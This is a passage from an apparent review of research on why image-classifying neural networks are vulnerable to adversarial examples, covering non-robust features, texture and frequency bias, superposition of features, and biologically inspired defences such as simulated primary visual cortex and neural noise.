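In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that networks can learn from wrongly labelled images without adversarial perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly, until it was 63.1% accurate on test images, and used it to label the whole CIFAR-10 training set. He kept only the 18,768 unperturbed images it mislabelled, with those labels. A new network trained on them scored 49.7% on correctly labelled test images. He also used a network that recognised handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress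 might be labelled "8". A network trained only on these pictures and labels then recognised 91% of real digits.

Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which a new network picks up what another network has learned by training on its labels. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a new network can learn that association from the mistake. Engstrom and colleagues agree that something like this happens but say it supports their view, since a network can only pass on features it uses, and the new network does well only if those features are useful. They add that the labels on Nakkiran's pictures also match a trained network's answers, yet a network trained on those pictures learns nothing useful, so matching labels alone can't be the explanation. That seems right, but a network can still learn from labels that look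 absurd by using only visible features, such as a green background, so Wallace's result weakens one inference from the original experiment.

Reiichiro Nakano's reply was about software that repaints a photograph in the style of a painting. The software works better with a robustly trained ResNet than with a standard one, but it also works well with VGG, an older network, without adversarial training. Engstrom and colleagues measured VGG's early layers, which the software relies on, and found them almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet.

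### Whether the features remain useful under other training methods

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features, which help networks trained on labelled pictures, are also useful to networks that learn without labels. They tested three methods: contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image; masked-image modelling, which teaches it to fill in missing patches; and diffusion, which teaches it to remove noise. They trained each network on filtered images like those of Ilyas and colleagues, then fitted a simple linear classifier to its internal features. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on natural images, so a score of 1 would mean that the filter had not reduced accuracy.

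| Images and training method | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of the four methods | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, with labels | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Li and colleagues report that adversarial examples made for a network trained with one method rarely fool networks trained with another. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

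Part of the drop may have a simpler cause. The filtering procedure starts from an unrelated photograph or from noise, and when the filter is a standard network, most of that starting image stays visible. Training with labels can teach a network to ignore the starting image, but training without labels provides no such signal. The filter was also a network trained with labels, so it may have left out other useful but fragile patterns that suit other ways of learning.

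The result is still suggestive about people, who learn to see mostly without labels. This might explain human robustness if only labelled training made networks sensitive to faint patterns, but learning without labels doesn't seem to make a network robust. Li and colleagues found that networks trained without labels were largely non-robust under AutoAttack, even when they had learned only from the supposedly robust features.

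Papers from 2026 mostly accept that useful non-robust features exist and study where they matter. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding from everyday photographs to biomedical images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use such features from "adversarial bugs" like Nakkiran's. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can cause mistakes without an attacker, and identifies ordinary test images on which robustly trained networks do better than standard ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to the way networks pack features together.

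### Texture and shape

Experiments with filtered images show that networks use patterns people don't notice, but not what those patterns are. One candidate is texture, which Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2019 with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always named the shape, while a standard ResNet-50 named the texture in more than three-quarters of the cases where it chose one or the other. When the researchers trained the network on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture uninformative, it relied mostly on shape.

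Training on the repainted photographs made networks better at handling some kinds of ordinary image damage, but that doesn't imply they resist attacks. A network's estimate of shape is still a function of the pixels, so an attacker with access to the gradients can search for a small change that disturbs it. This training also didn't make Feather and colleagues' metamers any easier for people to recognise, so a network can rely more on shape and still differ greatly from human vision in other ways.

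The difference in ordinary robustness between networks and people has also been shrinking as networks and training sets have grown. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, networks have overtaken people on some forms of noise, although the two still make systematically different errors. Networks can therefore become much more resistant to random damage without coming to see as people do.

### Fine detail and the width of the frequency band

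Networks may also learn to rely on fine detail. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and a pattern's spatial frequency is how quickly it alternates between light and dark across the picture. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail. Haohan Wang and colleagues found that filtering out the high frequencies made networks less accurate, according to Communications of the ACM.

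Networks can also classify many photographs from their high frequencies alone. One of the replies that Engstrom and colleagues answered described networks trained and tested on photographs with only the highest frequencies left. The pictures looked plain grey to people, but the networks' first choice was right for half of the ImageNet test images. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as another case of networks learning from data that seem meaningless to people.

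Removing high frequencies doesn't stop attacks, however. Communications of the ACM describes a defence called Defense-GAN, which rebuilt each picture without the high-frequency noise typical of adversarial examples. It worked until another team defeated it with changes on a larger scale.

Adversarial training makes networks more robust to adversarial examples and less sensitive to middle and high frequencies, but it can also make them worse at coping with image changes that people handle easily. The same Distill reply reported that it lowered accuracy on pictures with simulated fog, which mainly affects low frequencies, from 85.7% to 55.3%.

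People and networks also differ in how wide a range of spatial frequencies they use to recognize objects. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian and colleagues added noise to photographs at one narrow band of frequencies at a time and measured how much the noise impaired recognition. People were sensitive to noise in a band about one octave wide (its highest frequency is about double its lowest). The band for networks was two to four times wider, so noise at some frequencies impaired networks but not people. Adversarial training made the networks more robust but widened the band further. Networks can therefore become more robust without a narrow band like the human one, but these measurements don't show whether narrowing the band would also make them more robust.

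### Why people don't use the same patterns

The data-based account explains why a network would learn faint patterns, but the same argument seems to apply to people. A new network trained on pictures filtered through a standard network classified 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. A person who could use the faint patterns would also have extra evidence about what they were looking at.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may lack the visual acuity to see these patterns or be unable to take in fine patterns spread across a whole image. Others have proposed that the early visual system filters the signal out. None of these explanations can be complete, because people in the paired-image experiments responded slightly to the perturbations, in the direction the networks predicted.

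People also learn from different material than networks do. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that human vision develops among moving, three-dimensional scenes and alongside the other senses, whereas networks usually learn from still pictures that photographers chose to take. A faint pattern that identifies dogs in a collection of photographs may not identify them reliably in a park. The good results on CIFAR-10.1 don't show whether such patterns work outside photographs, because it is also a collection of photographs.

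Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people decide which pictures count as similar and a network need not use the same standard. Their theory assumes this human standard without explaining it. They experimented only on artificial networks trained on labelled photographs, so the results can't show whether people's eyes, brains or experience keep them from relying on the same patterns as networks.

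## Experiments on how networks pack features together

The data-based account describes which patterns a network learns, but not how it stores them. A layer with a few hundred units may have to represent thousands of patterns. If the layer packs them together, changing some disturbs the others, and an attacker could combine many small disturbances into a large error.

### Features as overlapping directions

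Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how the internal parts of trained networks work, usually treats a feature as a direction. The activity of a layer is a vector $h$ with one number per unit. If feature $i$ has the direction $v_i$, of length 1, and is present with strength $a_i$, then

$$h=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

Later layers can estimate the strength of feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$. The result is the feature's readout:

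$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The first term is the correct answer. The second is interference from every other active feature whose direction isn't perpendicular to $v_j$. A layer with $m$ units can hold only $m$ perpendicular directions, so if it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Nelson Elhage and colleagues developed this idea, which they called superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

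Suppose a layer with two units represents five features, with directions spaced 72 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with a strength of 1, the overlap between directions gives its two neighbours readouts of 0.31 and the other two features readouts of −0.81. The network can remove these false readouts by subtracting 0.31 from every readout and setting negative results to zero. That leaves 0.69 for the active feature and zero for the others. The estimate is too low, but it identifies the right feature. This works if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once.

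Now suppose all five are equally active. Their directions cancel, so every readout is zero. An attacker raises the two neighbours of the first feature by 0.1 and lowers the two far ones by 0.1. The first feature's readout rises by

$$2(0.1)(0.31)+2(-0.1)(-0.81)\approx0.22$$

although the feature itself has not changed. The four changes have a combined L2 length of 0.2. Spending all of that on the first feature would raise its readout by only 0.2, so the indirect attack is slightly stronger than the direct one. The best attack of this length combines the two and raises the readout by 0.32.

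This is Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about small changes adding up, applied to features instead of pixels. But overlap in a single layer gives an attacker a fairly modest gain. If $M$ features are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, an attacker who can set their strengths directly can move one readout $\sqrt{M/m}$ times as far as without overlap. This factor follows from the readout formula and isn't in the papers discussed here. It is 2.2 for five features per dimension, and reaching ten would take a hundred features per dimension. The effects could multiply over several layers, because the false activity in one layer is the input to the next.

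### Manipulating superposition in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct the list. The networks packed in more features when the features were sparser. As superposition formed, the networks' vulnerability to attack more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

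In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis took the experiment further. Their networks compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructed them:

$$h=Wx \qquad\qquad x'=\operatorname{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a negative $b$ removes small interference, as in the example with five features. The task has no classes, so an attack succeeds to the extent that it makes the reconstruction worse. The attacker could change the input by 10% of its average length.

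Gorton and Lewis first varied superposition by training 30 networks on features that were active in 10% to 100% of the inputs, depending on the network. Networks trained on sparser features had more superposition and were generally more vulnerable. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a gradient attack, vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In such a pair, an active feature pushes its partner's readout below zero, and the ReLU then sets that readout to zero.

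They then varied robustness by training new networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension than standard networks. In the pair they compared in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard network as in the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

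These experiments measure superposition by adding up the squared weights and dividing by the number of hidden units, which counts features correctly only if each feature's direction has a length of about 1. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that rescaling the weights changes the result, so shrinking a network's weights would by itself make the network seem to have less superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, partly addresses this problem by counting the features that networks drop altogether. In similar toy networks, adversarial training increased the number of dropped features at all four levels of sparsity tested.

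Elimadi also tried to connect superposition with the work of Ilyas and colleagues. He gave the network 30 strong features to represent robust features and 70 features that were 30 times weaker to represent non-robust ones. Each time, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. If real networks do the same, adversarial training may reduce superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack together.

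However, the design of the test makes this result unsurprising. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a weak feature was never larger than 0.2, so the attacker had several times the budget needed to fake any weak feature. The task was also reconstruction, so it didn't matter whether a feature helped to predict a class. Ilyas and colleagues were interested in non-robust features because they do help to predict classes.

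### Measuring superposition in trained networks

Nobody knows the full list of features in a network trained on photographs, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs another network's activity from a much wider layer in which few units may be active. Bereska and colleagues describe the basic version:

$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b) \qquad h'=W_{\text{dec}}z \qquad \text{loss}=\|h-h'\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$$

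The penalty $\lambda$ keeps most of the values $z_i$ at or near zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is then a candidate for the direction of one feature, and $z_i$ estimates that feature's strength.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks, one standard and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. When limited to the same number of active units (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence that the adversarially trained networks had less superposition, reasoning that more superposition means more features to capture and so a larger error.

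They write that they have no other hypothesis for the lower error, but the adversarially trained networks may simply use fewer features. Suppose a standard network uses 400 features in a layer of 512 units and an adversarially trained one uses 200. The second is probably easier to reconstruct, yet both layers have room for every feature to have its own perpendicular direction. The lower error would then reflect the smaller number of features, with no change in superposition. There is also some doubt about which networks they used, because the paper gives layer widths of up to 2,048. The final layer of ResNet18 has 512 units, while that of the larger ResNet-50 has 2,048.

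Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder units each picture activated. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for clean pictures to 351 under projected gradient descent, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. We would expect the first increase if a strong attack works by activating many overlapping features. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures may respond to any unusual activity with more active units, and the comparison doesn't include random noise.

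The main evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska and colleagues. They calculate each autoencoder unit's share $p_i$ of the total activity and convert the shares into an effective number of features:

$$F=e^{H(p)} \qquad\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

If four units have equal shares of the activity, $F=4$. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons in the layer gives their measure of superposition. Values above 1 mean that features must interfere.

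If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce this number. But adversarial training sometimes increased the number while also making the networks more robust. The number rose when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, and fell when the task was harder or the network was smaller. The team found both patterns across several kinds of network, including ResNet-18, and on images of digits, clothing and the CIFAR-10 dataset.

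The two studies measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Reconstruction error depends on how well a limited number of units can describe the activity, while $F$ depends on how evenly the activity is spread among the units. Neither measures the angles between features, and an increase in $F$ from half the number of neurons to three-quarters wouldn't force any features to overlap. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that adversarial training generally works by reducing the number of features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review this evidence in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is unclear how common or necessary this is in ordinary deep networks.

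A stronger test would reduce superposition in a trained network by some means other than adversarial training, and then attack the network. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to do this. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) may offer a starting point. It fine-tunes language models so that their features are nearly perpendicular, without reducing task performance, but leaves open how this affects adversarial vulnerability.

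### A different reading of the mislabelled pictures

The superposition account also has to explain why networks trained on slightly perturbed pictures with apparently wrong labels can classify ordinary photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues found. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain combinations of features that interfere with one another, though each feature is useful on its own. A new network can learn those features from the perturbed pictures and use them on ordinary ones.

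The example with five features shows how this might work and where the explanation is incomplete. The best attack on a readout raises the feature itself and also changes the features that overlap with it. So a perturbation towards "deer" should contain a faint trace of real deer features, and a second network could learn from that. The rest of the perturbation consists of features that matter only because the first network stores them in directions close to "deer". It's less clear why learning these would help the second network recognise a real deer, unless that network packs its features similarly. Gorton and Lewis offer this reading as a possibility but don't test it.

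Their account gives a reason why perturbations look like noise to people. If an attack works by slightly changing many unrelated features, we wouldn't expect the sum of those changes to look like any particular object. By contrast, Ilyas and colleagues have to assume that people can't see, or don't use, the patterns that predict the class.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

In a toy network, the experimenter can calculate what the best attack should look like and compare it with the attack a search finds. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, did this with an artificial classification task. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. After an attack, the team could check whether the true class had changed by adding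 up the evidence again, without asking people to judge.

Their network compresses the input $x$ into a narrow layer, $h=W_e x$, and then gives each class $c$ a score $z_c=w_c\cdot h$. There are more classes than units in the narrow layer, so the directions $w_c$ have to overlap. To find the change $\delta$ that does most to raise the score of a target class $t$ above that of the original class $s$, the proof goes as follows:

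1. A change of $\delta$ in the input changes the narrow layer by $W_e\delta$.
2. The difference between the two scores, $z_t-z_s$, therefore changes by $(w_t-w_s)\cdot W_e\delta$. This equals $g\cdot\delta$, where $g=W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g\cdot\delta$ is at most $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, with equality when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$.

For an L2 budget of $\epsilon$, the best perturbation is therefore

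$$\delta^{*}=\epsilon\,\frac{W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)}{\|W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)\|_2}$$

If the class directions were perpendicular, this attack would add evidence for the target class and remove evidence for the original one. When they overlap, it also changes the evidence for each other class in proportion to how closely that class's direction aligns with $w_t-w_s$. The network could therefore classify a cat as a dog partly because the attacker added a little evidence for "ship".

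Projected gradient descent found perturbations that closely matched those given by the formula. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations had a similarity of 0 to the formula's.

This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. The formula gives the gradient of the score difference in any linear network, whether or not its features overlap, so an attack that follows gradients should come close to it regardless. In a further test with 90 classes, an attack that doesn't use gradients matched the formula less closely, at 0.55. The survey by Shi and colleagues also notes that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

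Stevinson and colleagues learned more about the role of superposition by changing how much of it there was. When the narrow layer had as many units as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without also changing the true class. When they forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack.

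| Robust accuracy | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

In this task, packing classes into too few dimensions is enough to make a network vulnerable. The number of classes also increases from left to right along each row, which could make the task more fragile by itself, but comparing rows suggests that this isn't the main reason for the vulnerability. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

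### Why an attack on one network fools another

The same formula offers an explanation of transfer. If two networks have the same arrangement of directions but one is rotated relative to the other, their weights look completely different and yet the best attack is identical. A rotation $Q$ replaces $W_e$ with $QW_e$ and each $w_c$ with $Qw_c$, and since $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity,

$$(QW_e)^{\top}Q(w_t-w_s)=W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

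So transfer should depend on whether two networks arrange their features the same way, and Stevinson and colleagues found that the arrangement depends on the training data. When features often appear together, a network performs better if it places them where they interfere little. The researchers compared three kinds of training data. In the first, evidence for each class appeared independently. In the second, classes came in pairs that appeared together. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours tended to appear together.

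| Which classes appear together | Similarity of arrangement, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Attacks that transfer, 7 classes in 2 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbours on a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity is a correlation between the feature overlaps in two networks trained from different starting weights. Where the networks arrange their features differently, a combination of changes that adds up in one can cancel out in the other.

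Like Ilyas and colleagues, Stevinson and colleagues trace transfer to the training data, but the two groups disagree about what the networks share. Ilyas and colleagues hold that networks share useful but fragile patterns, and that such a pattern is fragile in any network that learns it. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which features it overlaps with. This would explain why Nakkiran's perturbations fool one network but not others trained on the same photographs, if they exploit overlaps that happen to exist only in the target network.

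### Vision transformers with and without a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then turned to photographs, mostly using vision transformers. They added a narrow bottleneck layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they calculated how strongly the perturbation pushed towards each class and compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes, which would have matched automatically. The table gives the results for the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset at an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

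| Bottleneck width | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual pushes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The more the classes overlapped, the better the overlaps predicted the attack. The same trend appeared in three other sets of photographs and in other architectures. In a ResNet-50, clean accuracy stayed above 94% at every width, so a loss of accuracy alone doesn't explain the trend.

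The high correlation at a width of 2 may be partly unavoidable. The output layer is linear, so the predicted and actual pushes both depend on movement within the bottleneck. In two dimensions there are few ways to move away from one class and towards another, so any successful attack is likely to resemble the prediction.

The last column is a bigger problem for the theory. If overlap between classes determined how vulnerable these networks were, the network with a width of 10 should have been much more robust than the one with a width of 2, but robust accuracy barely changed. As a share of clean accuracy, it was slightly higher in the network with the most overlap, at about 20% compared with 15%. Stevinson and colleagues note that accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures fell along with clean accuracy while robust accuracy did not, and take this as a sign that vulnerability isn't just a lack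 of capacity. That may be right, but it doesn't show that overlap between classes is the cause. Most of the vulnerability in all four networks may come from earlier layers, whose features the experiment didn't manipulate. Robust accuracy was also so low in all four that it had little room to fall further.

In the tests without an added bottleneck, the team varied weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights. Stronger weight decay made the network's final activity vary along fewer dimensions. As the number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The weight decay used in the team's other experiments gave 29 dimensions, enough to represent ten classes without overlap. The predicted pattern was strong only when the penalty was several times larger.

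Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary weight decay may therefore make networks more vulnerable. In Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, however, a stronger weight penalty reduced the tilt of the boundary, which suggests the opposite. The correlation shows what form an attack takes but not how large it has to be, so we can't use it to determine which effect is stronger.

Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues supports the claim that it isn't necessary. Small changes fooled their linear classifier for 3s and 7s almost every time, even though it had no hidden layer in which to pack features. Overlap between classes is more plausible as a cause in ImageNet networks, since ResNet-18 has to distinguish a thousand classes using 512 dimensions.

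### Training a network to keep classes apart

The layer-by-layer training of Ren and colleagues controls the internal arrangement of a network directly, though it works with distances between pictures instead of directions of features. The loss for each layer is

$$\left|\frac{d_{\text{between}}}{d_{\text{within}}}-\alpha\right|+\beta L$$

Here $d_{\text{between}}$ is the average squared distance between the layer's responses to pictures of different classes, and $d_{\text{within}}$ is the same average for pictures of the same class. The target ratio $\alpha$ is slightly above 1, so the classes need only a small separation. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, is an ordinary classification loss, computed with a random output layer that the team discards afterwards.

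The network had three hidden layers of 1,000 units each and was about as accurate on clean pictures as one trained in the usual way. It was also more robust to the one-step attack and random noise, most clearly in the deeper layers. The class centres ended up roughly perpendicular to one another, which is the arrangement in which Stevinson and colleagues' toy network had no adversarial examples.

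Ren and colleagues changed the training procedure as well as the geometry, so either could explain the improved robustness. A fairer comparison would train both networks one layer at a time and include the distance term in only one. And with ten classes and 1,000 units per layer, even the ordinary network had enough room to represent the classes without overlap.

### Packed features in brains

If brains also represent more features than they have dimensions, they should have the same kind of weaknesses. How serious these are would depend on the number of features per dimension. Nobody knows how many independent dimensions the activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex has or how many features it represents. Human robustness might come from having more dimensions per feature, from a better arrangement of the features, or from something unrelated to superposition.

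The account predicts more clearly how perturbations transfer from networks to people. A perturbation made for a network exploits the overlaps between that network's features, so its effects should mostly cancel out in a brain that arranges features differently. People would then resist perturbations made for networks even if equally small ones made for human brains could fool them. If people and networks learn partly similar arrangements because some things appear together in both photographs and everyday life, a weak effect should remain. The small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues measured fit this prediction, but they also fit the data-based account.

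The perturbations that do change people's answers seem to fit the interference explanation less well. If they worked mainly through interference, they should look like a jumble of unrelated features. The ones Gaziv and colleagues found look like the target animal, which is closer to what the formula predicts for features that barely overlap. However, they found them by attacking robustly trained networks, so the resemblance may reflect how those networks work more than how people see.

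None of these studies tested the predictions on people or animals. Ren and colleagues came closest, by comparing their network with recordings from the visual cortex of mice. They ranked the directions in which the network's activity varied, from most variation to least, and plotted how quickly the variation fell. The curve had two sections with different slopes, similar to one that other researchers had found in mice. A rapid fall suggests that similar pictures produce similar responses, which should help robustness. But many different arrangements of features could produce the same curve, so we can conclude little about superposition from the resemblance.

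Testing for superposition in a brain would be difficult. Neurons that respond to several kinds of object aren't enough evidence. Shi and colleagues point out that perpendicular features can also produce such neurons, if the features don't line up with individual neurons. Recording from too few neurons can also create false evidence of superposition. With ten recording sites, the directions for twenty categories can't all be perpendicular in the data, even if they are in the whole population.

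A behavioural test could avoid some of these difficulties. In the experiment with nine buttons, some people chose neither the original animal nor the target. If interference contributes to human errors, these answers should depend on the pair of animals involved, and the overlaps measured in IT could predict how. For example, a perturbation from dog to frog might make people answer "bird" unusually often, even though the perturbation contains nothing that looks like a bird.

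## Networks given properties of biological vision

Comparing brains with networks can show that they differ, but not which difference makes people harder to fool. To test whether a property of the visual system does, researchers can build that property into a network. If the property explains human resistance, the network should stay accurate under strong attacks that fool an otherwise identical network without it.

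A positive result shows that the property can make a network robust, though brains may get their robustness some other way. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the network's version of the property is always simpler than the biological one. Many of these studies also measure accuracy on pictures with ordinary damage such as noise, blur or fog, and some measure only that. Handling such damage is a separate ability from resisting adversarial examples, since adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy pictures.

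### Defences that hide the gradient

Projected gradient descent needs a gradient that points towards a harmful change. Gradient masking happens when a defence spoils that gradient without making harmful changes any rarer. For example, a network might round every pixel value to one of eight levels before processing it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the computed gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Slightly larger changes still push pixels to the next level, and some combination of them may fool the network.

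An adaptive attack is designed around a known defence. If the defence rounds values, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding step left its input unchanged. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over several runs. The attacker can also use a search that doesn't need gradients. Biological components often involve noise, thresholds or long chains of steps, any of which can mask a gradient, so a result from an ordinary attack alone is weak evidence that such a component helps.

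### A simulated primary visual cortex

The best-known addition is a model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area on the object-recognition pathway. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first compared existing networks with recordings from primates. Networks with a layer that matched V1 better were more robust to attacks. The team then replaced the first layers of ordinary networks with a fixed simulation of V1 and called the results VOneNets.

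*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes how the simulation works:

1. A bank of 512 Gabor filters scans the picture. Each responds to stripes of one width and angle in a small area, and the mix of widths and angles follows measurements of real V1 neurons.
2. Half the filters act as simple cells, which respond only if the stripes line up with the filter. The other half act as complex cells, which respond wherever the stripes fall within the area.
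3. The simulation adds random noise that resembles the variability of neurons.

The later layers learn in the usual way, but the filters never change.

VOneNets resisted attacks better than ordinary networks without being trained on adversarial examples. But they did so only for small perturbations, and adversarially trained networks resisted larger ones better, as Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) point out in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*.

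It isn't clear which part of the V1 simulation makes the network more robust. Kong and colleagues found that standard networks have far more units tuned to fine detail than macaque V1 does, and suggest that people resist small perturbations partly by ignoring high spatial frequencies. But the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that removing the high-frequency filters from the V1 simulation made the network less robust to white-box attacks, although it coped better with blur. The removal also left the network with fewer filters, which might explain some of the lost robustness. Still, if ignoring fine detail were the main source of protection, we would expect the removal to make the network more robust to these attacks.

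Copying V1's mix of filter properties does seem to help networks handle ordinary image corruptions. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reports that choosing the properties evenly from the possible range instead reduced robustness to these corruptions by 8.72% in relative terms. That figure does not cover adversarial attacks.

### Variable neural responses

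Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) studied why imitating this variability makes networks more robust. Noise could easily mask the gradient, so they averaged several gradient samples at each step when attacking their new noisy networks. Averaging eight samples shrinks the random part of the gradient by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, about 2.8.

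They also built a hearing network that adds noise to a simulated inner-ear response, and trained it to recognise spoken words. Under attack, it was only slightly less accurate than a network adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.001 on the sound wave. A network trained with noise but tested without it was still much more robust than one trained without noise, and VOneNets behaved the same way. Random gradients can make attacks harder, but there are none when the noise is off, so they can't explain the whole gain. Leaving the noise on during the test made the network more robust still.

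A simple model shows how noise in training could have a lasting effect. Suppose a network is right whenever an internal score is above zero. A clean picture gives a score of $m$, the attack lowers it by $s$, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The share of correct answers is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-s}{\sigma}\right)$$

Without noise, a score of 0.01 is enough for a correct answer. With $\sigma=0.5$, the score has to be 1 for the network to be right 97.7% of the time. So a network that learns to be accurate despite the noise must keep its scores well above zero. Even with the noise switched off, an attacker then has to lower the score by 1 instead of 0.01.

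The model also suggests why fixed filters might help. A layer that can learn could make its outputs so large that the noise hardly affects them, and the later layers would then not need a wide margin. VOneNet's filters are fixed, so they can't do this. Dapello, Marques and colleagues found that noise protected a network less when it was added after ordinary convolutional filters, but the 2021 study does not establish the exact role of the biological filters.

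Noise protects the network less as perturbations grow. The 2021 team trained a simple classifier to distinguish a noisy layer's responses to a clean picture from its responses to the attacked version. For small attacks, the two sets of responses overlapped heavily. For larger attacks, they were easier to tell apart, and the network's accuracy fell. Adding more noise hides larger perturbations but also blurs the differences between classes, so accuracy on clean pictures drops. In the hearing network, robustness peaked at an intermediate noise level.

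Noisy networks seem to work somewhat differently from adversarially trained ones. The team made many small perturbations to one photograph and tracked each network's responses layer by layer. The responses stayed close together in the adversarially trained network but spread out in the VOneNet. The hearing network with its noise switched off looked more like the adversarially trained one.

### Electrical links between cells in the retina

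Neighbouring light-sensitive cells in the retina exchange current through channels called gap junctions, which smooth the signal. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated a grid of such cells, one for each pixel. The voltage $V_i$ of cell $i$ follows

$$c_m\frac{dV_i}{dt}=-g_L(V_i-E_L)+\sum_j g_{\text{gap}}(V_j-V_i)+I_i$$

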